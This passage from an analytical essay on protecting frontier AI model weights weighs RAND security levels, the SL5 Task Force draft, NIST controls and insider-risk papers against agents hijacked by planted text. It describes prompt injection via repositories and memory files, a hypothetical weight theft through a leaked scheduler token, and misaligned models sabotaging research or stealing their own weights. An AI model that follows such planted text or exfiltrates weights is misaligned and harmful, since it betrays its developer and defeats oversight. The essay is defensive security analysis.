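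Least privilege at the third link could prevent many thefts with little effort, but it can't remove a permission that the task requires, such as permission to launch training jobs for an agent that runs them. This makes the fourth link the most important. If weights can be used only through a narrow interface, an attacker who steals a credential for that interface can submit permitted jobs but can't copy the files.

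The hypothetical job-scheduler theft, in which an outsider used a leaked token to start a job that could read checkpoints, shows how much difference this would make.

1. At SL1, least privilege should have kept the job's account from reading checkpoints it didn't need. If somebody had set the permissions too broadly, little else would stand in the way.
2. At SL2, the checkpoints would be encrypted and the company would log each read. But the storage service would probably decrypt the files for the job's account, and the log would show an authorised user. Monitoring of copies might catch the theft after it had begun.
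3. At SL3, the job would have to use a restricted interface, so the attacker's code couldn't simply open the files. Somebody might also have to approve the request.
4. At SL4, a hardware limit would slow the copying even if the attacker got past the interface.
5. At SL5, the network holding the weights would have no outside connection through which to send them.

SL3 is therefore the first level that should reliably stop this attack, provided the interface also covers research jobs. A company that exempted researchers' experiments would leave open the route the attacker used. The exemption would also go against RAND's advice, which includes research with trained large models among the settings companies should protect.

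The experts disagreed about output limits, which makes the fifth link less certain. Some told RAND that these limits were extremely useful and wouldn't seriously affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The experts also disagreed more broadly about SL4 and SL5. One view was that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and another was that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

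For defending against a hijacked agent, moving from RAND's SL2 to SL3 probably matters more than moving from SL4 to SL5. SL2 leaves out insider threats, so an SL2 target such as the one in Google DeepMind's framework wouldn't by itself commit a company to defend against an agent with an employee's access, though the company might do so anyway.

### The SL5 draft standard and compromised models

The SL5 Task Force, the industry project that Thiergart co-leads, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The standard describes "misaligned or compromised" AI models that try to sabotage research or steal their own weights as "a distinct form of insider threat". It also lists inputs designed to compromise AI systems among attackers' possible methods. This comes much closer to describing a hijacked agent than RAND's levels do, although an agent working for an outsider might try to steal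 another model's weights instead of its own.

The draft doesn't include measures specifically for misaligned AI. The task force thinks that defences against state attackers overlap substantially with those against a hostile model, and expects later versions to cover hostile models more directly. Version 0.1 is also deliberately incomplete. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, and leaves many everyday controls to existing government standards, so the lack of a rule on agents' tokens doesn't mean the task force considers them unimportant.

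Several of the measures would still restrict a hijacked agent. The standard calls for a network with no outside connections and, within it, more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Only systems that need direct access to weights belong there. Experiments that AI models write and run have to stay outside the enclaves, on confined machines with limited privileges.

The standard also bans interactive coding environments inside the enclaves, so an engineer couldn't open a coding agent there and ask it to debug a training job. The company has to test and sign all code before it enters. This protects against an agent that plants a few lines in a training script, if the review catches them. If another agent reviews the code, planted text might influence that agent too. The draft warns about inputs designed to fool AI code reviewers, and the review before code enters an enclave seems meant to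 be done by people.

The standard treats incoming text itself as a threat. Everything from outside, including prompts, code, images and configuration files, must stay in a separate staging area while software scans it for attacks. Anything the software flags or can't classify goes into quarantine. People then review all of the quarantined material or a sample large enough to check how well the software works.

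This would help with text that a company copies in along with packages, papers and datasets. The company also has to record which version of the detector checked each item, so it can rescan old material when detection improves.

But the detailed controls don't require a person to read material that the software passes, and the software might pass a believable setup instruction. The task force acknowledges that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". It asks companies to invest in detection research and lists the problem among its main open questions. This makes the isolated network and the enclaves more important, since they can protect the weights even when the screening fails.

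The rules on personnel are harder to apply to agents. The draft assigns one of five sensitivity levels to every position in a company and sets out background checks for the people in those positions. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. An agent doesn't hold a position, and its behaviour can change as soon as it opens a file. A better equivalent would be to check, before each sensitive action, what the agent has read and what it is trying to do.

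The rule on weight operations applies more easily to hijacked agents. Two people must authorise any privileged operation the company considers sensitive enough, and for operations on weights, at least one of them must hold the highest sensitivity level. If both approvals come from people, a hijacked agent can't complete such an operation alone.

A company is unlikely to have all these protections soon. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's project page, states that current best practices at frontier AI organisations don't reach SL5. The Task Force thinks that, on the current path, companies will likely automate AI research before they reach that level. Agents would then be doing the most valuable research before the defences designed for that situation were complete.

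### Company policies and general security standards

RAND designed its security levels to work alongside companies' own policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These policies require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. In 2024, RAND noted that the policies often defined security by the attackers a model should withstand but didn't yet include concrete plans for security measures.

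A hijacked agent is difficult to place in a policy that treats insiders and outsiders differently. The person who planted the text is an outsider, but the account with access to the weights belongs to an employee or an internal program. Anthropic's 2025 protections aim to stop non-state attackers. That group includes a stranger who plants text in a public issue tracker, so the goal should cover an attack through one of Anthropic's agents. A company whose policy excludes attacks by insiders would need to state whether it also excludes attacks by outsiders through an insider's agent.

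OpenAI's plans after July 2026 treat agents more directly as a threat, but they focus mainly on agents that escape from experiments rather than agents that legitimately have an engineer's access.

The Frontier Model Forum writes in its 2026 brief on agents that agents inside an organisation "can also potentially pose insider threats". It considers public-facing agents more exposed to untrusted text, but this difference is often small at an AI developer, where an internal research agent may spend much of its time reading public code and papers.

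The brief covers agents of all kinds and doesn't set security levels for weights. It addresses attacks on agents and agents' accidental mistakes, but not criminals who use their own agents for hacking. Its main contribution to the argument over RAND's levels is to distinguish an agent's model and harness from the infrastructure around them. Existing standards, including NIST's SP 800-53, remain relevant to the infrastructure, but the model and harness can fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security wasn't designed to handle.

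For weight theft, this suggests that older standards are most useful after the model has followed the planted text. SP 800-53 includes a control on where information may travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information". A rule that checkpoints may never leave one network applies equally to an engineer, her agent and a thief using either account. SP 800-53's control on data theft likewise covers intentional and unintentional leaks, and it calls for companies to test their defences.

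SP 800-53 repeatedly leaves each company to decide which systems or actions a control covers. A company could adopt the control on two-person approval but forget to include changes to storage permissions. A hijacked agent could then open the weights to an outsider with one request. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity management among the open problems for agents, so companies may not find a settled rule to copy.

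### AI models as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) argues that organisations should treat some AI models much as they treat staff with sensitive access. The memorandum, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, is about models used by US government agencies and their contractors, so it doesn't directly address the coding agents that an AI developer uses to build its own products.

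In this argument, an insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that can damage national security. AI models increasingly have such access. The memorandum reports that GenAI.mil, a US military AI service, has more than 1.3 million users, and that agents built with it may work with some of the military's most sensitive unclassified data.

Most American rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to personnel, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that these rules may not cover AI models. They consider the risk from a model "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person. That overstates the similarity for hijacked agents, because many copies of an agent may read the same text and respond in the same way, whereas a stranger usually can't turn thousands of employees against their employer with one paragraph.

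The memorandum uses an official definition of insider risk that is broad enough to include a hijacked agent, because an insider may cause harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An agent that follows injected instructions disguised as a debugging guide could qualify. But the memorandum concentrates on misaligned models, whose own goals lead them to act against their organisation's wishes, and on ordinary mistakes. It doesn't discuss an agent misled by an outsider.

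Its three proposals would help with such an agent to different degrees:

- Testing would examine whether a model can and will misuse its access in the setting where the organisation plans to use it. A model might pass if testers gave it only honest tasks, then follow an instruction planted in a document. The tests would need to include planted text.
- Continuous monitoring would look for harmful actions, report them and block them. This could work whatever had caused the action, though a theft disguised as routine work would be harder to recognise.
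- Control measures would limit the damage from a model that had got past both testing and monitoring. These should carry over best, because they don't depend on knowing why the model misbehaved.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), another paper on insider risk, is mainly about a trusted AI system that causes harm to achieve its own goals, but it also notes that AI systems can cause harm, especially if "subverted by external threat actors". That phrase describes a hijacked agent better than "misalignment" does.

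The distinction also affects how an organisation should respond to an incident. Pistillo and colleagues want clear rules for when a model should lose its access, followed by containment and a formal review. Removing access deals with the source of the danger when the model is misaligned, but when an agent has been hijacked, the source may be a line of text in a repository or a shared memory file. If the organisation shuts down the agent but leaves the text in place, the next agent that reads it could do the same thing.
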